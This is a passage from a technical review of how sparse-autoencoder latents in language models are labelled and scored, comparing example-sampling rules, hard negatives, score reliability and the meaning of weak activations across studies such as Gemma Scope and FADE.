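In the last row, the explainer's examples closely match the activating test passages because both are chosen for strong activation. van der Ben and colleagues describe their test passages as held out. But they also say that their standard set-up uses the ten strongest passages both as the explainer's examples and as the activating half of the detection test, so the two sets may overlap.

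### An invented example

Suppose an explainer writes a narrow label and a broad one for the same latent, with the following invented scores. The narrow label has a specificity of 0.98 and a recall of 0.9 in the three strongest deciles and 0.4 in the other seven, which averages to 0.55. The broad label has a specificity of 0.75 and a recall of 0.8 in every decile. Testing on hard negatives, which are non-activating passages that resemble the activating ones, lowers specificity to 0.85 for the narrow label and 0.40 for the broad one.

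| Test | Narrow label | Broad label | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deciles, random negatives | 0.765 | 0.775 | Broad, by 0.01 |
| Strongest decile, random negatives | 0.94 | 0.775 | Narrow, by 0.165 |
| All deciles, hard negatives | 0.70 | 0.60 | Narrow, by 0.10 |

The labels and the latent are the same in every row, but the broad label wins only the first test. A slight change to that test would remove its lead. The two labels would tie if 34% of the activating passages came from the three strongest deciles instead of 30%, or if about 9% of the non-activating passages were hard negatives.

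Weighting passages by activation strength would favour the narrow label too. If the strengths follow an exponential distribution, the three strongest deciles account for 66% of the total activation. With this weighting, the narrow label's recall rises to 0.73 and its accuracy to about 0.86, while the broad label's accuracy stays at 0.775.

The measured gaps on Gemma Scope are also small enough for such changes to matter. If we treat the medians as averages, the 0.02 detection lead of quantile labels over top ones would vanish if harder non-activating passages led the scorer to accept four more per hundred under the quantile labels than under the top ones. The 0.04 fuzzing lead would vanish if it accepted eight more. Nobody appears to have scored the three sets of labels against hard negatives, so we don't know whether the order would change.

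### Why random negatives rarely expose a broad label

Paulo and colleagues point out that most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the text. Random non-activating passages are therefore very diverse, and few of them relate to the latent's subject. Such passages can't show whether a latent fires on a word in every context or only in one, because nearly all of them lack the word.

If a broad label fits a share $b$ of non-activating text and the scorer applies it perfectly, specificity is $1 - b$, and accuracy falls by only $b/2$.

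If a latent fires only on grape harvests (about one passage in 10,000) but is labeled "harvests" (one passage in 1,000), nine out of ten passages that fit the label don't activate the latent. A test with 100 random non-activating passages still has about a 91% chance of containing no other harvest. On average, the overly broad label lowers accuracy by less than 0.001.

A label has to fit 6% of ordinary non-activating text to lose 0.03, which is about the gap between sampling rules. The grammatical label for the food latent easily fits that much, while a label that names a real but overly general subject hardly ever does. Testing on random negatives therefore exposes labels so vague that they fit almost anything, but not labels that cover ten harvests when the latent responds to only one.

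The usual complaint about spread samples is that they produce labels that are too broad. In a test with random negatives, such a label gains credit for every extra activating passage it covers and loses almost none for also covering passages that don't activate the latent. The gain in specificity that Paulo and colleagues found for labels from top examples may therefore understate the real difference.

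As a remedy, they suggest looking for counterexamples among latents with similar decoder directions. They cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels could not be used to tell such latents apart.

### What hard negatives do to the scores

Delisle and Tan ran this kind of test. The scorer read a label and a passage, and the score was based on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". They report AUROC, the chance that a random activating passage gets a higher score than a random non-activating one. They first used random non-activating passages, then replaced them with passages that activate a latent with a similar decoder direction. The labels and activating test passages stayed the same.

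For 100 randomly chosen latents in each of eight standard dictionaries, scores fell from between 0.70 and 0.83 to between 0.64 and 0.71. The averages over the eight dictionaries were:

| Explainer | Scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | Mistral Small 24B | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.76 | 0.68 |

The drop of 0.08 to 0.12 is at least twice as large as any gap between sampling rules on Gemma Scope, although the two studies use different kinds of score. The first pair of models leads only with random negatives, where Qwen seems to be the better explainer or Mistral the better scorer. With hard negatives, the two pairs score about the same.

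Hard negatives also changed a comparison between dictionaries. A few very large values can make a language model's activations vary mostly along one direction, and Delisle and Tan trained a second set of dictionaries with that direction removed, a method they call bypass. They compared labels for the 100 latents that mattered most to the model's predictions. With Mistral as the explainer, the scores for three of the eight models were:

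| Model | Negatives | Standard dictionary | Bypass dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Random | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| GPT-2 | Hard | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Random | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hard | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Random | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Hard | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Harder test passages can reverse a result, but they don't always. With random negatives, bypass has a clear lead for all three models. With hard negatives, it keeps that lead for Pythia-1.4B but loses it for the other two. When Qwen2.5 32B wrote the labels and Mistral scored them, bypass stayed ahead on GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B even with hard negatives, though by a smaller margin.

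The score for the standard Qwen2.5 7B dictionary rose from 0.59 to 0.63 with hard negatives, so passages chosen by decoder direction are evidently not always harder for the scorer. Two latents can have similar directions but fire on text that looks different, which makes the passages easy to tell apart.

Delisle and Tan didn't compare sampling rules. Their label tests included Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, but with dictionaries they had trained themselves. For the two public suites, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, they examined only how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations.

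Their dictionaries were much smaller than the one in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, with 14,336 latents for Gemma 2 9B instead of 131,072. A larger dictionary probably contains closer neighbours for each latent, which would make this kind of test harder, so hard-negative scores from dictionaries of different sizes may not be comparable.

A more general problem with hard negatives is that specificity depends on how similar the researcher makes them to the activating passages. With random negatives, specificity estimates how often the label correctly rejects ordinary text. A hard-negative score is useful for comparing labels on the same passages, but it means little as an absolute number. Reporting the two specificities separately would show how well a label works in a search of ordinary text and how well it separates its latent from similar ones.

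### Two kinds of false mark in fuzzing

Fuzzing is quite a different test when the false marks are in activating text instead of non-activating text. The table shows how two labels for an invented latent that fires on the word "harvest" would do on each version, with the marked word in bold.

| Item | Correct answer | "text about farming" | "the word 'harvest'" |
|---|---|---|---|
| combines began the wheat **harvest** in late July | 1 | 1 | 1 |
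| the court **adjourned** until Monday morning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| combines began the **wheat** harvest in late July | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both labels lead to the right answer on the second item, because the sentence isn't about farming. Only the label that identifies the right token leads to the right answer on the third.

If fuzzing puts its false marks in non-activating text, it partly repeats detection and has the same trouble with broad labels. With false marks in activating text, a label that names the token can do well even if its subject is far too broad. This could affect how the sampling rules rank. If top examples tend to produce labels that name a subject, and random examples produce labels that describe the marked words, then false marks in non-activating text would favor labels from top examples, while false marks in activating text would favor those from random ones.

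A latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B shows how easy the first kind can be. Its label describes web links that contain query parameters. Paulo and colleagues report a fuzzing score of 0.97 and a simulation score of 0.19. In simulation, the model had to predict which parts of a link activate the latent, and it mostly got them wrong. In fuzzing, it only had to distinguish marked links from marked text that wasn't a link, and the label was enough for that. Fuzzing would have been much harder if the false examples had marked the wrong part of a link.

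The fuzzing test of van der Ben and colleagues uses only activating passages, and mean scores were 0.51 to 0.57, barely above chance. EleutherAI's scorer had also failed on such items for GPT-2. These results come from different models and dictionaries, so the type of false mark may not be the only cause of the low scores. But a fuzzing score of 0.76 from one pipeline can't be compared with 0.55 from another unless both teams say where they put the false marks.

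### How much a new draw changes the score

Even with a fixed method, a score can change with which passages are randomly drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, using dictionaries outside Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each latent, they took the 100 most strongly activating passages and drew ten of them at random, five times. Gemini Flash wrote a new label from each draw, and they scored each label separately.

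Each "draw" here thus repeats one rule, which is close to top-activating sampling. But if a latent fires in fewer than 100 passages, the pool includes even its weakest activations. The corpus had only 10,000 passages, and in a related experiment on it, only 143 of 258 active Pythia latents fired in at least ten.

Reliability across draws, measured by the intraclass correlation, was low. On Apertus, 93% of the variation in detection scores came from the draw or other noise. Averaging several draws would help. The next table applies the Spearman–Brown formula, which turns the reliability $r$ of one measurement into that of an average of $n$ measurements:

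$$r_n = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

| Score and model | One draw | Average of five draws | Draws needed to reach 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, Pythia | 0.18 | 0.52 | 14 |
| Detection, Apertus | 0.07 | 0.28 | 40 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 0.35 | 0.73 | 6 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 0.16 | 0.49 | 16 |

The target of 0.75 is the level van der Ben and colleagues call good. Generating forty labels per latent and testing each one separately would cost far too much for a whole dictionary.

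Small changes in scores can produce these figures. The detection test had ten activating and ten non-activating passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation of detection scores across latents was also about 0.05 to 0.06, so one or two changed answers are enough to reorder the latents. A test on 200 passages, like Paulo and colleagues', has smaller steps and less noise. If all the noise came from the test passages, using ten times as many passages would raise the reliability of detection to 0.68 on Pythia and 0.43 on Apertus. The real improvement would be smaller, because some of the noise comes from the labels.

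Average detection scores barely changed across the five draws, staying between 0.611 and 0.629 on Pythia and between 0.599 and 0.604 on Apertus. Average fuzzing scores varied by less than 0.01 on both models. Averaging over a couple of hundred latents largely cancels the errors for individual latents.

The ranking of latents was much less stable. Judging from the overlap that van der Ben and colleagues report, the top ten latents by detection score on two different draws of test passages had about one latent in common on Pythia and fewer than one on Apertus. Chance alone would give about 0.4 on Pythia and 0.6 on Apertus. For fuzzing, two or three of the ten recurred. When only the wording of a label changed and the test passages stayed the same, about nine of the top ten for detection recurred on Pythia.

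A latent's score can change even when its label barely does. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly identical labels about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that this variation came from the passages used for testing.

Their average simulation scores support this. On Pythia, the mean was highest on the third draw, at 0.52, and lowest on the fifth, at −0.12. The same draws were highest and lowest on Apertus, at 0.46 and −0.13. If chance had acted separately on each latent, averages over 159 or more latents would hardly have moved. Something must have changed for all the latents at once, and the selection of test passages is the most likely cause.

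An average over hundreds of latents can reveal a small difference between sampling rules, but only if every label is scored on the same test. For a single latent, even a large difference may be luck if the test has only twenty passages. Someone who writes a label under each rule and keeps the higher-scoring one should test both on the same large set of passages.

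## Whether weak activations mean the same as strong ones

Whether to use the top examples or a spread depends largely on what a latent's weak activations mean. If they are noise, the strongest passages are enough to write a label. If they carry the same concept in milder or less typical forms, as when the invented harvest latent fires weakly on salmon, the strongest passages lead to a label that is too narrow. Weak activations could also carry a different concept. If the latent fired strongly on harvests and weakly on old age, no single phrase could describe both, and an explainer given a spread sample would have to reconcile two unrelated sets of passages.

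### How well passages fit a label as activation falls

The earliest measurements come from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which studied a one-layer language model. One latent it examined fires on Arabic script, which a program can recognise without a language model. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. That share rises with activation strength, from 25% where the latent is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5.

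A share of 25% is about 190 times the rate in the training text, so even the weakest activations make it much more likely that a text is Arabic.

Bricken and colleagues offer three explanations for the results at weak activations. The program may miss some of the Arabic text, such as the spaces and punctuation between words. The latent's activation may reflect the language model's confidence, so that weaker activations include more mistakes. Or the dictionary may have too few latents, so that concepts without a latent of their own appear as weak activations of several others. Only the third explanation would make the weak activations a mixture of different concepts. EleutherAI's results on GPT-2 are consistent with the third explanation, since weak activations were less related to a latent's main concept, especially in coarser dictionaries.

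A latent for DNA sequences supports the first explanation. At weak activations, it often disagreed with a strict test for the letters A, T, C and G. But in all except two of the disagreements that Bricken and colleagues displayed, the text was DNA and the test had missed it, for instance because of a space between TGG and AGT.

Weak activations also seem to depend partly on chance in training. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different random start and found a matching Arabic latent in its dictionary. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second latent was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1.

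Bricken and colleagues chose these latents because they were easy to check. Their manual ratings covered a more typical set of 412 activation intervals from 162 latents and neurons. The annotator's hypotheses fitted the stronger intervals better. Many latents were consistent over the whole activation range, but some were consistent only over the top 60% and quickly became harder to interpret below that.

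These intervals have equal widths, though, and most activations can fall in the lowest ones. If a latent has 4,000 activating examples with exponentially distributed strengths, the top 60% of the range contains only about 3% of them. The latent could look consistent over most of its range and still be hard to interpret on nearly all the text that activates it. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that most activations are small and fall in the less interpretable intervals.

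*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) examined the same question in Claude 3 Sonnet, where the concepts are too abstract for a simple program to recognise. For each of four latents, Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations on how well the text matched the proposed label. The strongest activations all matched closely, and the match became looser as activation fell.

Some of the passages with weaker activations were clearly related to the label. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. A latent for transit infrastructure, such as trains and tunnels, fired weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. This connection is less direct, although a through-hole has something in common with a tunnel. Templeton and colleagues chose all four latents because they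 were straightforward to interpret, so the weak activations of other latents may be harder to interpret.

These ratings also depend on the label. A passage about harvesting a kidney looks like noise under the label "harvests of field crops" but fits "harvesting in any sense". If a label describes the strongly activating passages well but is slightly wrong about the latent as a whole, it will get lower ratings on weaker activations, even if the latent responds to one concept throughout. Templeton and colleagues list this among the possible causes of the decline.

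### Testing passages without a label

In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem by leaving out the label. A judge sees five 32-token passages. Four activate the latent, and the fifth, the intruder, activates only other latents. The judge has to pick out the intruder, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time. In each trial, the four activating passages come from the same decile of activation strength, so Paulo and Belrose can calculate accuracy separately for each decile.

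The main results come from four dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves on 105 latents and found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other passages came from the highest decile. They saw only about 10 to 20 sets of passages per latent, so they could not measure individual latents decile by decile. Llama 3.1 70B did the same task on 1,800 latents.

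Accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest decile than on the weakest, but it was clearly above chance even on the weakest. For the latents that were easiest to interpret overall, accuracy stayed above 75% in the lower deciles. It dropped more steeply for the others.

Weak passages therefore usually have something recognisable in common. This may differ from what the strong passages have in common, because the test never mixes passages from different deciles. A latent that fired strongly on harvests and weakly on old age could score well on both its strong and its weak passages.

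A second test compares the deciles directly. The judge is given five passages that all activate the latent and has to find the one that comes from a different decile. Llama 3.1 70B was the judge for 3,700 latents.

| Four passages from | Odd one out from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest decile | Weakest decile | 51% |
| A low decile | A high decile | About 13% |
| Guessing | | 20% |

In Paulo and Belrose's tests, Llama almost never did better than chance with four weak passages, whichever decile the fifth came from. Most latents therefore don't seem to measure degree, from mild to intense, because a latent that did should be about equally easy to test in both directions. The results also rule out that most latents simply switch on for one concept, since their strong and weak passages would then look alike and accuracy would be about 20% everywhere.

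One possible reason is that strong passages closely resemble one another, while weak ones vary. A passage about a kidney stands out among passages about harvests of wheat, barley, rice and potatoes, but a passage about a wheat harvest doesn't stand out among passages about honey, a kidney, contact lists and years of practice. The wheat passage may even look like the most typical of the five, which would explain why Llama picked it less often than chance.

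This suggests that the concept has a clear core and a loose edge, and that many weak activations are less typical examples of it. They are unlikely to be pure noise. Llama picked out a weak passage from among strong ones less often than it picked out a passage that didn't activate the latent, so weak passages must resemble strong ones to some extent.

Latents could still differ widely around this average. If Llama always picked the weak passage when it looked different and guessed otherwise, 51% accuracy would mean that the weak passage looked different in about 39% of the sets. Some of those cases could involve a second concept, but the test doesn't distinguish a second concept from a looser form of the first.

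Paulo and Belrose also used a small embedding model to measure how similar passages from different deciles are. Even for the deciles furthest apart, its scores separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. They had fine-tuned the model on examples with marked tokens, which raised the correlation between its scores and human accuracy on the intruder task from 0.42 to 0.78.

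They included one Gemma Scope dictionary, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, only to check whether the different scores agreed. On 50 of its latents, intruder accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with fuzzing and 0.67 with detection. They report no results by decile for Gemma Scope, and their Llama 3.1 8B dictionaries were EleutherAI's, not Llama Scope's.

### What a threshold does to the weak end

Anthropic's dictionaries used the plain ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged, however small. Their training loss also penalised each activation in proportion to its size. Gemma Scope's loss instead adds a fixed penalty for each active latent.

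A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with those of other active latents. Let $r$ be the amount of that direction in the language model's vector, and $a$ the activation that gives the lowest loss. With a penalty of $\mu a$, as in Anthropic's dictionaries, training minimises $(r-a)^2 + \mu a$, which gives

$$a = r - \frac{\mu}{2} \quad \text{if } r > \frac{\mu}{2}, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

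With a fixed charge of $\lambda$, as in Gemma Scope, the best choice is

$$a = r \quad \text{if } r > \sqrt{\lambda}, \text{ and otherwise } 0$$

If $\mu = 3$ and $\lambda = 2.25$, the latent fires only when $r$ is above 1.5 under both rules. A passage with $r = 1.6$ gets an activation of 0.1 under the first rule and 1.6 under the second. For $r = 9.6$, the activations are 8.1 and 9.6. The stronger activation is therefore 81 times the weaker one under the first rule, but only six times under the second.

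Raising $\mu$ to remove more weak activations also shrinks the strong ones, so researchers who train with this penalty have a reason to accept some weak activations. A JumpReLU threshold can remove weak activations without changing strong ones. Real latents overlap, so the formulas are only a rough guide, but they explain why Gemma Scope latents have no activations just above zero, the range where the Arabic latent was 25% specific.

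Templeton and colleagues report that rounding activations below a threshold to zero can make latents more specific at the weak end without substantially increasing reconstruction error. This is plausible. If activations follow an exponential distribution, zeroing those below half the average removes 39% of the activations, but only 9% of the total activation and 1.4% of the total squared activation.

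A threshold also changes which activations fall in the weakest decile. Without one, the weakest decile of this distribution runs from zero to about 0.1 times the average. After the cut at 0.5 times that average, it runs from 0.5 to about 0.6 times the same average. A result for the weakest decile in a ReLU dictionary therefore can't be carried over to the weakest decile in a JumpReLU dictionary.

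Gemma Scope's threshold does not remove the problem, since labels from top examples were still less accurate on its weak deciles. The SmolLM2 dictionaries instead keep the 32 strongest latents on each token, so whether a weak activation is kept depends on the other latents. Llama Scope's fixed threshold removes that dependence but may not suit every latent, and He and colleagues still caution against relying on weakly activating examples.

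### Counting activations equally or by size

How well a label fits a latent depends on whether every activating passage counts the same. Let $m_i$ be 1 if passage $i$ fits the label and 0 if it doesn't, and let $a_i$ be its activation. The share of $N$ passages that fit is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i m_i \quad \text{with equal counting, or} \quad \frac{\sum_i a_i m_i}{\sum_i a_i} \quad \text{with weighting by size}$$

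Seven of the twelve passages for the harvest latent are about crops. The label "crop harvests" fits them much better under some methods than others.

| How passages count | Share that fits "crop harvests" |
|---|---|
| Equally | 58% |
| In proportion to activation | 78% |
| In proportion to squared activation | 89% |

Bricken and colleagues weighted the Arabic latent's activations by size and found that most of the total came from Arabic script. This weighting makes weak false activations matter less.

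*SAEExplainer* also uses the size of activations to score labels. A language model writes five texts that should activate the latent and five neutral ones. The score uses the strongest activation in each text, averaged over each set. If one label's texts reach 20 once and 0 four times, their average is 4, the same as for a label whose five texts all reach 4. Counting the texts that activate the latent would distinguish the two labels, giving one for the first and five for the second.

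The main argument for weighting examples by activation size is that strong activations affect the model's predictions more. This is well founded for a one-layer model, because the latent's effect on the scores for the next token is nearly proportional to its activation. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic latent, predictions of Arabic text got worse where it had been most active, and worsened by a smaller amount where it had been about half as active. For models with many layers, they say the argument rests on conjectures and heuristics.

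Even where the argument holds, weak passages should get less weight but not be ignored, because a latent usually has many more weak passages than strong ones. Weak activations of different latents can also add up on the same token. Forty activations of 1.5 in mutually perpendicular directions move the reconstruction by a squared distance of 90, while a single activation of 9 moves it by 81. A later layer could depend on a combination of weak activations even if removing any one of them did little harm. Someone who understood each latent only at its strongest would then miss the combination's effect.

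### Predicting when a latent fires, or describing what it adds

A latent always adds the same direction to the reconstruction, even when the texts that activate it seem unrelated. A weak activation on the kidney passage just adds less of it than a strong activation on the wheat harvest. Later layers may still respond differently to small and large amounts.

So a latent can have a consistent effect without responding to a consistent set of texts. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) distinguishes several criteria that researchers use for calling a unit monosemantic, including whether it fires on coherent inputs, detects a particular concept or plays a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another. Researchers who disagree about whether the harvest latent's weak activations belong to its meaning may be using different criteria.

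A label based on strong activations may be good enough for steering a model, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* gives an example where it isn't: shutting a model down whenever a "code error" latent fires too much. If the latent also fires on many things that aren't code errors, the model would be shut down far too often. A higher threshold would prevent some false alarms but miss some real errors.

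The Arabic latent illustrates this trade-off. Treating any activation as a sign of Arabic text would be wrong about 19% of the time. Counting only activations above 5 would be wrong about 2% of the time, but would miss all the Arabic text that activates the latent more weakly.

Every activation should count equally if the label is meant to predict whether a latent is active at all, and the explainer then needs passages from the whole range of activation strengths. Weighting activations by size makes more sense when the label is meant to describe what the latent contributes. In that case, the explainer may learn more from the output tokens that the latent promotes than from additional passages.

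## Which latents end up misdescribed

Each sampling rule tends to fail on a different kind of latent. Some latents get a poor label under all three rules because the passages don't contain the information the explainer needs. There is little direct evidence, since Paulo and colleagues published labels under two rules for only two latents, the buffer and food ones. For most other kinds of latent, researchers have measured the errors without varying the rule, so the rule's role has to be inferred from how each error arises.

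### Four measures of a label

A low detection score shows that a label is poor but not what is wrong with it. Puri and colleagues designed FADE to tell several kinds of mistake apart. They applied it to 1,000 latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, in a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents, and had GPT-4o mini write and rate the test texts. FADE has four measures:

- Clarity is high if new texts that GPT-4o mini writes from the label activate the latent more strongly than ordinary sentences do.
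- Responsiveness makes a similar comparison within an existing corpus. GPT-4o mini rates how well each sentence fits the label, and the measure compares clear fits with clear misfits.
- Purity is high if nearly all the sentences that activate the latent most strongly fit the label.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the latent's activation makes the model write more about the concept in the label.

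Clarity and responsiveness use the same formula. Let $A$ be the chance that a random text that fits the label activates the latent more than a random text from the comparison group. The score is then

$$|2A - 1|$$

If a latent activates on almost no ordinary text, its clarity is roughly the share of the new texts that activate it, as long as ties count as half.

Purity is the average precision of the rated sentences, ranked from strongest activation to weakest. It is calculated by finding the share of fits so far at each sentence that fits, then averaging those shares. If the fitting sentences are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, purity is (1 + 1 + 3/5)/3, or about 0.87.

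For faithfulness, let $R_0$ be the share of continuations that express the concept when the latent is set to zero, and $R_{max}$ the highest share at any of the strengths tried. The score is

$$\frac{R_{max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

or zero if no setting increases the share.

Puri and colleagues illustrate the typical patterns with four latents.

| Latent | Problem with the label | Low measures |
|---|---|---|
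| 128 | It names "belt", but the latent fires on "under someone's belt" | Clarity |
| 1776 | It names "each", but the latent also fires on unrelated words | Clarity, purity |
| 7657 | It gives only the main one of several meanings | Purity |
| 10647 | It is too broad | Responsiveness, purity |

FADE can easily give high clarity, purity and responsiveness scores to a label that is too narrow, which is the error people most often blame on top examples. In the harvest table, the seven passages about crops are also the seven strongest. The label "crop harvests" would therefore get perfect purity and responsiveness scores on the table's twelve passages, although it misses five of them. Clarity would probably be high as well, because new texts about crop harvests would activate the latent.

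FADE's results don't compare the sampling rules either. Puri and colleagues varied how many examples the explainer received, but always drew them at random from the 1,000 sentences that activated each latent most strongly, to avoid outliers. That pool is about 0.001% of their 89 million sentences, so their method is a mild form of top-activating sampling.

| Examples | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
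|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.17 |

Using ten times as many examples improved three of the measures by only 0.02 to 0.04. More passages from the same pool may make a pattern clearer, but they can't show the explainer a use that never activates the latent strongly.

### Latents with more than one use

Top-activating sampling is most likely to fail on a latent that responds to several related senses but most strongly to one. In the measured case, the buffer latent, the top examples led to a label that left out "buff" and "Buffy". Accuracy by decile shows the same weakness across the about 500 latents that Paulo and colleagues tested, though some of the passages those labels missed may have been noise rather than other senses.

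A label that covers every sense of a latent doesn't always score higher. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne compare labels from EleutherAI's Delphi library with labels written by interpretability researchers. For one latent, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. A researcher's label added "thus far" and "to date", and scored 59%. If half of the test passages were activating, then using Delphi's label, the scorer accepted at least 95% of them, so the other phrases could have helped with at most 5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne think the qualifications in careful labels confuse the scorer.

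Random and quantile-stratified sampling are riskier for latents whose pattern is clear in the strongest activations but vague in the weaker ones, because the weaker passages can hide it. The food latent is again a single measured case, but Parkhamchuk and Payne also report that strong activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, more than 98% of the total, look much noisier.

They also grouped 27 latents by how much of the total activation came from the single most common token. The best available label scored 92% on average where that token supplied at least half of the activation, and 77% where it supplied less than a tenth. Each of these two groups had only five latents, and the sampling rule didn't vary. Still, the choice of examples probably matters least for latents that depend on one word, since almost any sample will contain that word.

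A latent with unrelated meanings can be misdescribed under any rule for choosing examples. Suppose it has 4,000 activating examples, half about harvests and half about old age. Activation strengths are exponentially distributed within each half, but are twice as high on average for harvest passages. On average, only about 2% of the forty strongest passages, or less than one passage, would be about old age. A label based on those forty would leave out half of what the latent responds to.

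A random sample would contain about twenty passages on each subject, but an explainer limited to one phrase would still struggle to cover both. PRISM avoids that problem by labelling each cluster separately.

The low purity that FADE measured for latent 7657 suggests it has several meanings, but the effect of the sampling rule on such latents is an inference. Two labels for a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct show how much results can differ. One published label lists names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", while Puri and colleagues' label describes the word "is". The neuron responds to both, and to some patterns in computer code. The label with the names scored 0.77 on simulation, but its purity was close to zero.

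### Latents tied to a phrase or a context

A label can name the right word and still be much too broad, as with "belt". Puri and colleagues found similar labels for latents that respond to "self" and to "make". The label for the "self" latent describes frequent use of the token in object-oriented programming. Responsiveness was 0.93 and purity 0.81, but clarity was low. The latent doesn't fire on every "self", and it fires on some other tokens.

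If a latent fires only on "under someone's belt", changing the sampling rule probably wouldn't help much, because every activating passage, whether strong, weak or randomly chosen, contains the whole expression. The explainer is given it but leaves it out of the explanation. Hard negatives would help, such as a passage about a leather belt where the latent doesn't fire.

The prompt may contribute to these misdescriptions. Puri and colleagues told the explainer to focus on the marked tokens and ignore the rest of the sentence unless it was absolutely necessary. They also gave it "Presence of the word 'all'" as an example answer. An explainer that follows those instructions may well reduce an expression to its marked word.

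These errors seem more common in larger dictionaries. The next table compares Gemma Scope dictionaries of two widths for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Labels | Latents in the dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 16K | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Puri and colleagues | 65K | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Neuronpedia | 16K | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65K | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |

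Paulo and colleagues found the opposite on detection and fuzzing, where the larger dictionary for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher. The studies used different models and dictionary widths, but they also used different tests. Larger dictionaries tend to have more specific latents. If the label for such a latent is slightly too broad, many new texts written from the label won't activate the latent, so clarity falls. Detection hardly changes, because random non-activating passages rarely match the label.

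### When similar text leaves a latent silent

Low clarity doesn't always mean that the label is at fault. The latent itself may fire on some texts and not on others that look just like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without using labels. For each latent they proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected 15 activating snippets, ten of them the strongest and five drawn with a preference for stronger activations. Each snippet ran from ten tokens before the activating token to ten after it.
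2. GPT-4.1-mini read the snippets and wrote ten new texts that shared their common traits and varied in the same ways.
3. They ran the new texts through the language model and counted how many activated the latent. That share is the latent's sensitivity.

Unlike recall, which measures a label, sensitivity is a property of the latent. If a latent fires on only half of the texts that people can't distinguish from its activating examples, about half of the new texts generated from even an excellent label will fail to activate it.

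Tian and colleagues examined a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents and kept 2,061 after filtering. Of these, 1,347 had a label score of at least 0.9 on an automated test. Most of those were also sensitive, but 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

Eight latents with label scores above 0.9 never fired on the new texts. For three of them, this may be because the new texts began with the words meant to activate the latent, leaving no earlier context. Each latent was also tested on only ten new texts, and a latent that fires on a quarter of similar texts would fire on none of the ten about 6% of the time.

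To check whether the new texts were similar to the activating examples, people compared them without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated only one of the failed texts "unrelated". Few of the failures therefore happened because GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that didn't resemble the examples.

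Feature absorption is one known cause of misdescribed latents. A general latent for harvests may not activate on grape harvests because the dictionary has a separate latent for those. The label "harvests" is then too broad, but none of the sampling rules would show this clearly, because the explainer would have to detect that grapes are missing from forty passages.

Average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often latents fire, and also appeared in seven other sets of smaller dictionaries, each with a different design. Some of the drop in clarity that Puri and colleagues found may therefore come from the latents themselves. But that drop was larger, even though the dictionary grew only from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, so imprecise labels probably contributed too.

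These results cover relatively common, simple latents. To be included, a latent needed 15 activating examples within 2 million tokens, and at least 90% of its shortened snippets had to activate it again. The filters removed 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones.

### Latents that fire very often

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) examines latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens, including those in Gemma Scope. In early layers, some of them track structure, such as a token's position in the text. In late layers, more of them carry signals about the output. They don't seem to be an accident of training, because a new SAE trained on activations with these latents' directions removed learned almost no dense latents.

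Activating examples are little help in explaining latents that track position or fire very often. A 32-token passage doesn't show its position in the original text, so an explainer can't tell from it that a latent tracks position. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens fires about 3 million times in 10 million tokens, so its forty strongest passages are extreme cases, while a random sample may look like ordinary text.

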